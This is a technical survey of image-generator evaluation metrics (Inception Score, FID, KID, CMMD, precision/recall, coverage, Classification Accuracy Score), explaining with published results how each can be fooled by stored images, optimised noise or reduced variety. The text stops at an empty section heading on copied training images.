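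The robust FID has also been used in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which reports it alongside the ordinary FID on the reasoning that the robust version penalises improvements from adversarial patterns.

Robust classifiers are still far from human vision. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones gave confident labels to a narrower range of images, but even for the most robust, that range was far wider than that of real photographs. Images found by following the gradient began to resemble the real object only for the few classes with the narrowest range.

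Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used BigGAN to make 1,008 images on which two of four robust classifiers disagreed, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and each classifier matched their choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, but no classifier did noticeably better than the others, though one could have.

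Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images, so this test doesn't have the same limitation. These classifiers agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers did not calculate Inception Scores, but their images show that a search can find pictures that a robust classifier labels differently from most people. Such pictures could raise a robust Inception Score as much as correctly labelled ones, because the score doesn't depend on whether the label is correct.

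## The Fréchet Inception Distance and images built to match its statistics

Unlike the Inception Score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones and uses the network's internal features instead of its label probabilities. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an improvement on the Inception Score. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) still calls it the de facto standard and notes that researchers use it to choose designs and settings as well as to report results.

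### From features to a distance

The calculation begins by running each real and generated image through the Inception network up to its last pooling layer, just before the network assigns labels. The output for each image is a list of 2,048 numbers, or a point in a 2,048-dimensional feature space. Heusel and colleagues used all the training images and 50,000 generated ones.

The next step is to calculate a mean, μ, and a covariance, Σ, for each of the two sets. The mean is the average point. The covariance is a table with 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how strongly two features rise and fall together. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is:

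FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two means. In the second term, the trace (Tr) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so Tr(Σ_r) and Tr(Σ_g) are the total variances of the two sets. Multiplying the matrix (Σ_r Σ_g)^½ by itself gives Σ_r Σ_g. Its trace is large when both sets vary a lot in the same directions. If the two covariances are identical, this matrix equals Σ_r and the second term is zero.

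With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In general, it treats each set as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points. The FID is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud can move to form the other.

Heusel and colleagues note that two distributions are the same only if the averages of every polynomial of the features agree, but for practical reasons they used only the first two orders, which give the mean and covariance. These still contain about 2.1 million different numbers for each set of images. Given enough images, a high FID means that the real and generated features differ, but an FID of zero means only that their means and covariances agree.

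To test the metric, Heusel and colleagues damaged a set of celebrity photographs in six ways, including blurring them, covering parts with black rectangles and replacing some with ImageNet images. The FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. When *Demystifying MMD GANs* repeated the comparison, the Inception Score behaved more consistently than in the original test, so part of the FID's advantage may depend on details of the method.

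### The one-image-per-class generator

Heusel and colleagues also proved that a set with one confidently labelled image per class gets the highest Inception Score possible for its size, but treated such a set as perfect and did not count the result against the score. Lucic and colleagues later wrote that a model with one image per class would do badly on the FID, but its FID depends on which images it stores.

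Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, whose values follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a variance of 1. The real data then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, half from the spread within each class and half from the gap between the classes. A generator that stores only the centre of each class has the right mean but a variance of only 1. Its Fréchet distance from the real data is (√2 − 1)², or about 0.17.

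A generator that stores −√2 and √2 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so its distance is exactly 0 even though it still has only one point per class. Moving the points outwards adds enough variance between the classes to make up for the missing variance within them.

In 2,048 dimensions, a thousand images cannot compensate completely. The following bound is a derivation from the formula, not a measured result:

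1. The differences between 1,000 points and their own mean add up to zero, so at most 999 of them are independent. The covariance of the stored images therefore has a rank of at most 999, which means they vary in at most 999 directions.
2. That leaves at least 1,049 directions in which the stored images do not vary at all.
3. Moving the real cloud onto the stored one requires removing all the real variance in those directions. The cost is lowest if they are the directions in which real images vary least.
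4. The variances in those directions are the 1,049 smallest eigenvalues of the real covariance, so the FID is at least their sum.

One can place 1,000 equally likely points in feature space so that the distance exactly equals the sum of the 1,049 smallest eigenvalues. One image per class therefore guarantees a bad FID only if this sum is large. If it is close to zero, the FID depends on which images are chosen. With 2,049 stored images, just over two per class, the lower bound is zero.

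Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, show how to match any mean and covariance with a limited number of points. For each direction in which the data vary, they place one point on either side of the mean, at a distance equal to the square root of the total variance, and give the points in high-variance directions a higher probability. With one feature, this produces −√2 and √2. With all 2,048 Inception features, it needs up to 4,096 points. Some of these may not correspond to any image, since the features are never negative.

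Ordinary photographs that weren't chosen to match the statistics do much worse. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) measured the FID between separate sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs. It was 24.3 with 2,000 photographs in each set and 1.99 with 25,000, falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of photographs.

To a first approximation, this error depends on 1/n + 1/m for sets of n and m images. A store of 1,000 random photographs, compared with a very large reference set, should therefore have an FID of roughly 24, about the same as two sets of 2,000 compared with each other. The approximation is less reliable when there are fewer images than features, so the true value could differ noticeably.

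An FID of 24 is poor by current standards, since the best ImageNet generators now score close to 1. But it is about the same as the best CIFAR-10 result in Heusel and colleagues' paper, 24.8, though the comparison is loose because different code can change the scale. The score of 24 suggests that Lucic and colleagues were right about stores of ordinary photographs, although in 2017 such a store would have matched a respectable trained generator.

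The FID depends on sample size, which researchers usually regard as a flaw. That dependence helps here because 1,000 stored images remain a small sample no matter how many times the generator draws from them.

### Noise with the right mean and covariance

Chen also matched the statistics with actual images. He started with 512 noise images of 64 by 64 pixels and adjusted their pixels by gradient descent so that the set's mean and covariance approached those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7. A separate set of 512 real photographs had an FID of 58.6 against the same reference. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted noise images scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

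One important limit of the experiment is its small sample, which is why even real photographs score 58.6. A reference set of 512 images has a covariance of rank at most 511, so another 512 images can in principle match that covariance exactly. They could not match the covariance of a large reference set, for the same reason that the thousand stored images could not.

The other limit is that Chen used the same reference photographs to optimise the noise and to score it, so the noise could fit the accidental features of that sample, while the separate photographs could not. The published numbers only narrow the noise's score against fresh photographs to between about 7 and 159, because the square root of the FID obeys the triangle inequality. If the noise and the fresh photographs differed from the reference set in unrelated ways, the two FIDs would add up to about 83, which is worse than the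 real photographs' score. The experiment therefore shows that noise can match a given set of statistics, but not that it would beat real photographs in an ordinary evaluation.

Another of Chen's tests avoids both limits, though it uses artificial points in feature space instead of images. He built a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, then drew fresh samples from it. With 2,000 points per set, the samples had an FID of 24.5, against 24.3 for real features. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99, so the two were no easier to distinguish with more data. Alfarra and colleagues had already used noise to game the FID, which suggested that actual images can come close to this ideal case.

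Chen's own statistic, ZID, did distinguish the sets. It uses the same features but compares individual images instead of reducing each set to a mean and a covariance:

1. Pool the real and generated images and measure how similar each pair is, in three different ways.
2. For each measure, add up the similarities within the real set and within the generated set. Take a weighted sum of these two totals, and also their difference.
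3. Compare these six numbers with the values expected if the labels "real" and "generated" were random.
4. Combine the six comparisons so that one large discrepancy is enough for a high score, even if the others are small.

A higher ZID means a greater difference from the real images. The noise scored 17.2 and the separate photographs 0.86. Chen shuffled the labels 499 times, and no shuffle produced a score as high as the noise's. For the two-cluster distribution, the median ZID was 84.3, compared with 0.32 for real features.

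The comparison favours ZID, because Chen optimised the noise to match the FID's statistics, not ZID's. For each real photograph, a more thorough attacker could search for a noise image with the same 2,048 features. If the search succeeded, ZID and every other metric based on those features would score the noise the same as the photographs.

### Lowering the FID by matching class predictions

The FID uses features instead of labels, but the two are closely related, because a single linear step turns the 2,048 features into the raw scores that become class probabilities. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated whether this allows a generator to lower its FID without making better images.

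"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" first maps which parts of an image affect the FID most. In generated portraits, these were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people, so the Inception network labels portraits with whatever else it detects, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". To get a very low FID, a face generator has to produce such objects as often as they appear in the real images.

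They then selected images from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, so that each predicted class was as common as among 50,000 real images. This lowered the FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 candidates with the same unmodified generator and optimised a weight for each candidate to minimise the FID. They then drew 50,000 images according to these weights, allowing repeats.

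As a check, they recalculated the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions rather than with ImageNet labels. The last column shows the change in this CLIP-based distance.

| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −10.7% |
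| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −4.9% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found no clear visible improvement despite a 60% drop in the FID. A drop that large would be obvious to anyone if the FID measured visible quality. The images with the largest weights and those with the smallest both included realistic and visibly flawed faces, in about equal proportions.

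Most of the improvement came from the network's most confident predictions. The FID fell sharply even when the researchers kept only each image's few most likely classes and matched how often those classes occurred together.

A set of portraits with the right number of seat belts is closer to the real set, and the small improvement with CLIP features may reflect this. But a two-thirds reduction in the distance is hard to justify when another set of features shows a change of only 4%.

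The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet, so training can push the generator to imitate ImageNet-related details. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at similar FIDs, its faces were more distorted. StyleGAN2 also scored clearly better on the CLIP-based distance, and people in an earlier study had preferred its images.

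They still consider the FID useful. Very high values reliably indicate failed training, and the metric tracks a single model's progress well. They advise more caution when comparing models with different designs or training methods, and recommend checking any improvement with features from a network not trained on ImageNet.

Lee and Kim examined a case where the FID got worse as the images apparently got better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a text-to-image diffusion model. Using more denoising steps raised its score on ImageReward, a network that predicts which images people prefer, but also raised its FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

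They split the FID into contributions from different directions in feature space. At 50 steps the FID was 14.6, and 24% of it came from a single direction, which ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The same direction accounted for two-thirds of the increase in FID between 15 and 50 steps. The FID rose mainly because the pictures became simpler than the COCO photographs in the reference set, which is not a visible defect.

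### Kernel-based alternatives

*Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same Inception features but doesn't treat them as Gaussian. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures the similarity between two points, and calculates a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two generated images, and y and y′ are two real ones. The result is zero if generated images are, on average, as similar to real ones as the images within each set are to each other. The kernel of the KID is:

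k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

The product x·y multiplies the two images' values for each feature and adds up the results, and d is the number of features, 2,048.

The KID's main advantage is that small samples don't bias it. Two sets of real images have an average KID of zero at any size, while the FID between two sets of 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images was still about 8.1. *Demystifying MMD GANs* also constructed an example in which the FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) offers estimators that reduce this error, but they estimate the same distance, so images built to match the mean and covariance of real images would still score well.

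The KID has a similar weakness. Its kernel is a cubic polynomial, so it depends only on averages of products of up to three features, which capture the mean, covariance and skewness (how lopsided the distribution is). *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) warns that a low KID therefore doesn't guarantee that a model covers the full range of the real data.

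With one feature, the KID is 3a² + 3b² + c², where a, b and c are the differences between the two sets in average value, average square and average cube. For the stored points −√2 and √2, these averages are 0, 2 and 0, the same as in the real data, so the KID is also zero. The two sets first differ in the average fourth power, which is 4 for the stored points and 10 for the real data.

The KID also failed to detect the optimised images in the experiments above. Chen's noise scored −0.00005 and real photographs 0.00001, both practically zero. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that their weighted selection gamed the KID as thoroughly as the FID.

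A Gaussian kernel avoids this weakness because it makes the MMD zero only if the two distributions are identical. The kernel is defined as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), so similarity falls with distance at a rate set by the width σ. The table applies the three distances to the one-feature example, with σ = 1.

| What the generator outputs | Fréchet distance | KID | Gaussian-kernel MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes in full variety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
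| Only the points −1 and 1 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.037 |
| Only the points −√2 and √2 | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Only the right-hand class, in full variety | 1.17 | 19 | 0.140 |

All three distances are larger for the missing class than for either pair of stored points. Only the Gaussian kernel gives a positive value for −√2 and √2, and that value is larger, meaning worse, than its value for the class centres.

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) combined this kernel with CLIP features in a metric called CMMD. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, while the Inception network was trained on about a million images in 1,000 classes. To show the value of the kernel, they moved four clusters of points further and further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance constant. The Fréchet distance from the starting distribution stayed at zero, while the MMD, multiplied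 by 1,000 as in CMMD, rose from 0 to 244.9.

They also compared the metrics with human judgement by showing raters pairs of images, one from Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its output in steps, and one from a version of Muse that stopped early. The raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of cases and the version that stopped early in 6.9%.

| Metric (lower is better) | Full model | Shortened model |
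|---|---|---|
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The FID and the KID both gave the worse model the better score, while CMMD ranked the two models as the raters did. The test used 1,633 prompts with three raters per pair, so the human preference is clear, but it compared only two versions of one model. The test is stronger evidence against the FID and the KID than for CMMD.

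A Gaussian kernel guarantees that the distance between different distributions is not exactly zero, but the distance can still be tiny. If the width in the one-feature example is 10 instead of 1, the points −√2 and √2 get a value below 0.0000001, while −1 and 1 get about 0.00007. The matched points look better again, as they do on the FID. CMMD also uses a width of 10, although its effect there depends on how far apart CLIP features usually are. Jayasumana and colleagues report that changing the width made little difference to the overall trends.

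CMMD may also give the one-image-per-class generator too good a score. Suppose the generator stores one random photograph from each of 1,000 equally common classes. The expected squared MMD between these photographs and the real data is (1 − s)/1,000, where s is the average kernel similarity between two different photographs of the same class. CMMD multiplies the squared MMD by 1,000, so its expected value is 1 − s, which is always below 1. The full Muse model had a CMMD of 0.721. The two values refer to different image collections, but the stored photographs could well match or beat a capable generator's score.

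Chen found a related weakness in small samples. He replaced up to half of the real features in a set with slightly altered copies of others, then restored the original mean and covariance. Scores from the FID, the KID and a test using a Gaussian kernel of medium width had almost no correlation with the share of copies. With a much narrower kernel, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98. A kernel test detects near-duplicates only if its kernel treats very close points differently from moderately close ones.

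Berthet and colleagues' metric, MIND, projects the features onto random directions, sorts the real and generated values along each one, and compares the sorted lists. Like the Gaussian-kernel MMD, it is zero only for identical distributions. In the one-feature example, it gives 0.67 for the class centres and 0.70 for −√2 and √2, before a scaling factor is applied. But it is not very sensitive to a slight loss of variety in small samples. When Chen moved 200 CIFAR-10 features 5% closer to their average, MIND detected the change in 18% of trials, compared with 8% for the FID, 6% for the KID and 97% for ZID.

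All of these metrics also depend on the network that supplies the features. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP learned from natural images, which makes CMMD less suitable for medical scans. Croce and colleagues showed that CLIP is also vulnerable to the kind of attack that works on the Inception network. A generator that copied a large collection of real photographs would do very well on all of these metrics.

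## Generators that outscore real photographs by reducing variety

Two common sampling techniques, truncation for GANs and guidance for diffusion models, push trained generators towards one image per class. Users can adjust the strength of either without retraining the model, and at high strengths both raise the Inception Score above that of real photographs.

### Truncation

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, by Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, introduced BigGAN, which makes each image from a requested class and a list of random numbers. During training, the numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero. The user can truncate these numbers without changing the network, by picking a threshold and redrawing any number further from zero than that.

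Numbers near zero are the most common in training and produce the most typical images of a class. As the threshold falls, the images become clearer and more alike, so the classifier labels them more confidently and H(y|x) drops. H(y) stays high because the user still requests every class equally often. At a threshold of zero, all the random numbers are zero, so the generator can produce only one image for each class.

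Brock and colleagues reported these results for BigGAN at 256 by 256 pixels, where real photographs score 233:

| Threshold | Inception Score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142.3 | 8.7 |
| Chosen for the best FID | 178.0 | 7.7 |
| Chosen to match the Inception Score of real photographs | 233.1 | 9.3 |
| Chosen for the highest Inception Score | 291 | 25 |

A little truncation improves both metrics because the individual images get better. With more truncation, the FID worsens as variety disappears, but the Inception Score keeps rising because it doesn't measure variety within a class.

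Truncation doesn't always work this well. Many of Brock and colleagues' larger models produced artefacts when given truncated inputs. Only 16% of models trained without an extra penalty tolerated truncation, compared with 60% of those trained with it. On a much larger collection of 292 million photographs with 8,500 labels, the Inception Score usually peaked at a moderate truncation threshold instead of one close to zero. Brock and colleagues suspected that this was partly because those labels cover more varied images.

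### Guidance

At each denoising step, a diffusion model uses a network to estimate the remaining noise. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to make this estimate both with and without a class label, by leaving out the label for a random share of the training images. When generating, they combine the two estimates:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × (estimate with label) − w × (estimate without label)

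With w = 0, this is ordinary sampling. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested class from images in general.

To see why this reduces variety, write p(x|c) for the probability of image x within class c. By Bayes' rule, p(x|c)/p(x) is proportional to p(c|x), the probability that a classifier derived from the model would give image x the label c. Guidance therefore samples approximately from:

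p(x|c) × p(c|x)^w, rescaled to add up to 1

Suppose a model draws three kinds of lynx equally often, and this classifier gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.50 of being a lynx. With w = 4, their shares of the images change from a third each to 67%, 29% and 4%, and the average probability of the right label rises from 0.76 to 0.91. As w grows without limit, only the most confidently labelled kind remains. Real models follow the formula only roughly, because their noise estimates are imperfect.

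These are some of Ho and Salimans' results for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 denoising steps:

| w | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 7.27 |
| 0.1 | 106.1 | 4.53 |
| 0.3 | 158.5 | 2.43 |
| 0.4 | 183.4 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 298.0 | 7.86 |
| 2 | 377.4 | 15.93 |
| 4 | 421.0 | 21.53 |

Real photographs score about 166 at this resolution, judging by the setting that Brock and colleagues matched to them. The model passes that level between w = 0.3 and w = 0.4, while its FID is still close to its best, and reaches two and a half times that level at w = 4. (Ho and Salimans' text has the FID falling as w increases, but their results show it rising beyond w = 0.3.)

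An earlier form of guidance, by Dhariwal and Nichol, followed the gradient of a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans worried that it might raise the Inception Score as an adversarial attack would. Their own method uses no image classifier and produces the same trade-off, so the high scores don't depend on fooling a classifier. Strongly guided images are recognisable, but they vary less and their colours are oversaturated.

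### Measuring quality and variety separately

The FID combines quality and variety in one number, so it can't show which changed. In 2018, Sajjadi and colleagues proposed measuring them separately, as precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator covers. Their method groups real and generated images into clusters in feature space, then compares how much of each set falls into each cluster to produce a curve of possible precision and recall values.

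Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that this method fails on truncated generators. Truncation makes StyleGAN's generated faces look better, but the method gave them lower precision as truncation increased. The researchers suspected that truncation packs many images into a small region, which can form a cluster without any real images, so the method scores good images as unrealistic.

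Their replacement uses distances between neighbours:

1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and compute their features with VGG-16, an image classifier.
2. Around each real image, draw a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together, these spheres approximate the region that real images occupy.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one of these spheres.
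4. Draw spheres around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one of them.

With this method, a fully truncated StyleGAN had high precision and zero recall. Precision and recall also distinguished two versions of StyleGAN that had almost the same FID. One produced good faces with reduced variety, while the other produced faces that nearly all had visible flaws.

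Guidance has the same effect as truncation. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) reports results on ImageNet at five guidance strengths. Each increase in strength raised precision and lowered recall, with either four or eight sampling steps.

### Current generators and real photographs

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* compares real validation photographs with recent ImageNet generators. This selection leaves out generators trained with the paper's own method:

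| Images | Inception Score | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 232.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.68 |
| PixNerd-XL | 318.8 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.10 |
| VAR-d30 | 304.6 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| MAR-H | 299.5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.56 |
| pMF-L | 261.7 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 2.72 |
| DDT-XL | 309.3 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| REPA-E | 298.3 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| BAR-L | 281.9 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
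| RAE-XL | 261.0 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.16 |

Excluding that method, all 22 generator entries in the full comparison beat the real photographs on the Inception Score, and 18 have lower recall. VAR-d30, for example, scores 72 points higher than the photographs but covers 59% of the real images, compared with 66% for the photographs.

All 22 generators also have higher precision than the validation photographs, though their images can't be more real. The photographs' precision is only 0.75 because a quarter of them fall outside every sphere around the reference photographs, presumably because they are unusual. A generator can exceed 0.75 by avoiding unusual images.

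The last four generators in the table have higher Inception Scores than the photographs, with equal or higher recall. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that a generator has lost variety.

Their recall also doesn't prove that these generators have kept all the variety of real photographs. Recall depends on whether the spheres around generated images reach a real image, but not on how often the generator produces similar ones. A generator that produces a rare pose a tenth as often as it should could keep its recall if a few examples still appear among 50,000 generated images.

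Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested this weakness with artificial data in ten clusters. When they made nine of the clusters gradually rarer together in the generated set, the recall metric of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues failed the test. The metric passed when the clusters were removed one by one.

### How the stored images score

The generator with 1,000 stored images scores very low on recall because it produces exact duplicates. In a sample of 50,000, each stored image appears about 50 times, so the third-nearest neighbour of every image is one of its own copies, and the sphere around it has a radius of zero. A real image falls inside such a sphere only if its features are identical to those of the generated image. Recall is therefore zero, or at most 2% if the stored images are among the 50,000 reference photographs. Precision can still reach 100%, because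 a stored reference photograph always lies inside the sphere around that photograph in the reference set.

Removing the duplicates before the calculation would undo this protection. The third-nearest neighbour would then be a different picture, probably from another class, and the spheres could cover much of the real data.

*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case where the generated set contains only the two training images that are furthest apart. If the sphere around each generated image extends to its nearest neighbour in the set, which is the other image, it contains all the training data, and precision and recall are both 1.

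A sample with only two different images can have a precision and recall of 1, even with the full 50,000 images and k = 3, where each image's sphere reaches its third-nearest neighbour. Suppose the sample has one copy of any reference photograph A and 49,999 copies of B, the reference photograph furthest from A. Precision is 1 because both are real photographs. The spheres around the copies of B have a radius of zero, but the sphere around A reaches B and therefore contains every reference photograph, so recall is also 1.

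Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, noted the general problem. Generated images include many outliers, and the large spheres around them inflate recall. Their two metrics use only spheres around real images:

- Density counts how many real spheres contain each generated image, averages the counts and divides by k.
- Coverage is the share of real spheres that contain at least one generated image.

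Duplicates no longer affect the radii, and the trick with A and B stops working. B fills only the spheres that contain it, which should be very few for an image that far out.

Coverage also has a known expected value for a perfect generator. With N real images and M generated ones, drawn independently from the same distribution, it is:

1 − [(N − 1)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)…(M + N − k)]

Naeem and colleagues recommend using 10,000 real images, 10,000 generated images and k = 5, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969. If the stored images are ordinary photographs, the same formula can estimate their coverage. Extra copies of an image fall in the same spheres as the first, so M is effectively 1,000 and the expected coverage is about 0.38.

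| Metric | 1,000 ordinary photographs, stored and repeated | Fresh real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | about 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.66 |
| Density | about 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | about 0.38 | 0.97 |

The precision and recall of fresh photographs come from the comparison of current generators, and the other values follow from the definitions. Coverage also shows the missing variety, but less clearly than recall does. Coverage depends on the size of the reference set. With 50,000 real photographs, the stored images would have a coverage of only about 0.09.

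*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) points out that a few images in a crowded region can lie inside the spheres around many real images at once. This raises density, which has no upper limit. A generator that stored the most typical photograph of each class should therefore get a density above 1 and outscore the real data.

### Training a classifier on the generated images

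Lesort and colleagues evaluate a generator by training a classifier on its images and testing that classifier on real ones. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) calls the resulting accuracy GAN-train and pairs it with GAN-test, the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones.

GAN-test measures only quality. Shmelkov and colleagues acknowledge that a generator that memorised a single training image would score very well on it. To show that GAN-train detects a loss of variety, they added slight noise to the CIFAR-10 training set and compared all 50,000 images with a random 5,000 of them. GAN-test stayed at 95%, but GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%. The FID rose only from 27.1 to 29.6, which could have meant either worse images or less variety.

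Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the idea to the leading generators of the time. For each generator, they replaced every image in ImageNet's training set with a generated one of the same class, trained a standard classifier on the generated images, and tested it on the real validation photographs. The classifier's accuracy is the generator's Classification Accuracy Score.

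They tested BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, and VQ-VAE-2, which learns to compress images into codes and then to generate new codes. They also compressed and restored the real training photographs with VQ-VAE-2, producing near-identical copies. These are results at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 331.8 | 2.47 |
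| Near-identical copies | 69.9% | 203.9 | 8.69 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 43.4 | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 339.1 | 20.75 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 15.7% | 316.3 | 14.37 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 214.6 | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 109.4 | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 41.0% | 49.5 | 28.67 |

Even with BigGAN-deep at its best setting, top-1 accuracy, which counts only the classifier's first choice, fell from 73.1% to 42.7%, a relative loss of 41.6%. Top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right label anywhere among the first five choices, had a relative loss of 27.9%. The paper's abstract swaps the two relative losses.

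The heaviest truncation comes closest here to producing one image per class. Its Inception Score of 339.1 is the highest in the table, above that of the real photographs used to train the Inception network. But a classifier trained on the images generated at this truncation recognises only one real photograph in twenty.

Neither older metric predicted classifier accuracy. Across the truncation settings, accuracy had a correlation of −0.86 with the Inception Score, so higher scores went with worse classifiers. Its correlation with the FID was 0.16, close to none. VQ-VAE-2 produced a much better classifier than BigGAN-deep despite scoring far worse on both metrics. BigGAN-deep at a truncation of 1.0 beat the near-identical copies on both metrics, but its classifier was 31 percentage points less accurate than theirs.

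The results for settings above 1 call for some caution. As Ravuri and Vinyals describe it, a setting of 2.0 redraws only numbers outside the range from −4 to 4, which should change almost nothing. Yet the Inception Score at that setting is 49.5, while Brock and colleagues reported 171.4 for BigGAN-deep without truncation. Settings above 1 probably spread the random numbers more widely than in training, which would add variety but lower quality.

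The accuracy for each class also shows which classes a generator fails on. After training on BigGAN-deep's images, the classifier recognised no real photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

Low variety did less harm when Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it. The most heavily truncated images then raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2%, while VQ-VAE-2 images and more varied BigGAN-deep images lowered it. The real photographs already supplied the variety, so the quality of the added images probably mattered more.

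Ravuri and Vinyals list three ways in which a flawed generator could still get a good Classification Accuracy Score:

- It could mix real-looking images with noise. If the noise looks nothing like real photographs, the classifier can still learn the right labels from the rest.
- Its images could teach the classifier to give the right label a probability of only 0.51 when it should be 1. Accuracy ignores the difference.
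- It could memorise the training set, which gives the same accuracy as the original photographs.

The metric therefore detects a generator that outputs the thousand stored images, but not one that stores all 1.3 million training photographs. It also takes more work to calculate than the other metrics because each evaluation requires training a new classifier. In 2019, this took 10 hours and cost about $15.

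### Recent criticism of the newer metrics

Räisä and colleagues collected the known failures of precision, recall and their successors, turned them into simple tests on artificial data, and applied the tests to six pairs of metrics. Every metric failed many of them. In one test, the real data formed two separate clusters and the generator produced a single broad cluster covering both. None of the six metrics that measure variety passed. In another, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others, and none of the twelve metrics detected the difference reliably.

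They concluded that none of these metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Density, for example, is 1 for identical distributions but reached about 200 in some tests where the distributions matched poorly. This also limits comparisons of current generators. A recall of 0.67 is informative mainly because real photographs scored 0.66 under the same conditions.

These distributions are much simpler than real images, but Räisä and colleagues argue that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complex data, which may combine several of the problems. Their warning is reasonable, but the tests don't show how often the failures change the ranking of real image generators. The researchers accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful, and for detecting lost clusters they recommend the precision metric of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues together with Park and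 Kim's probabilistic version of precision and recall.

A generator can produce rare images too seldom without lowering its score on recall metrics, and much of the recent work concerns this weakness. *CADMA* (2026) argues that most such metrics reduce variety to geometry, so they can give high recall to a generator that covers the real data poorly. It proposes a new coverage measure. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) instead defends the full precision-recall curves of Sajjadi and colleagues. Single values of precision and recall describe only the ends of the curve, while the part in between shows differences in how often the generator produces each kind of image.

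## Copied training images in a public competition

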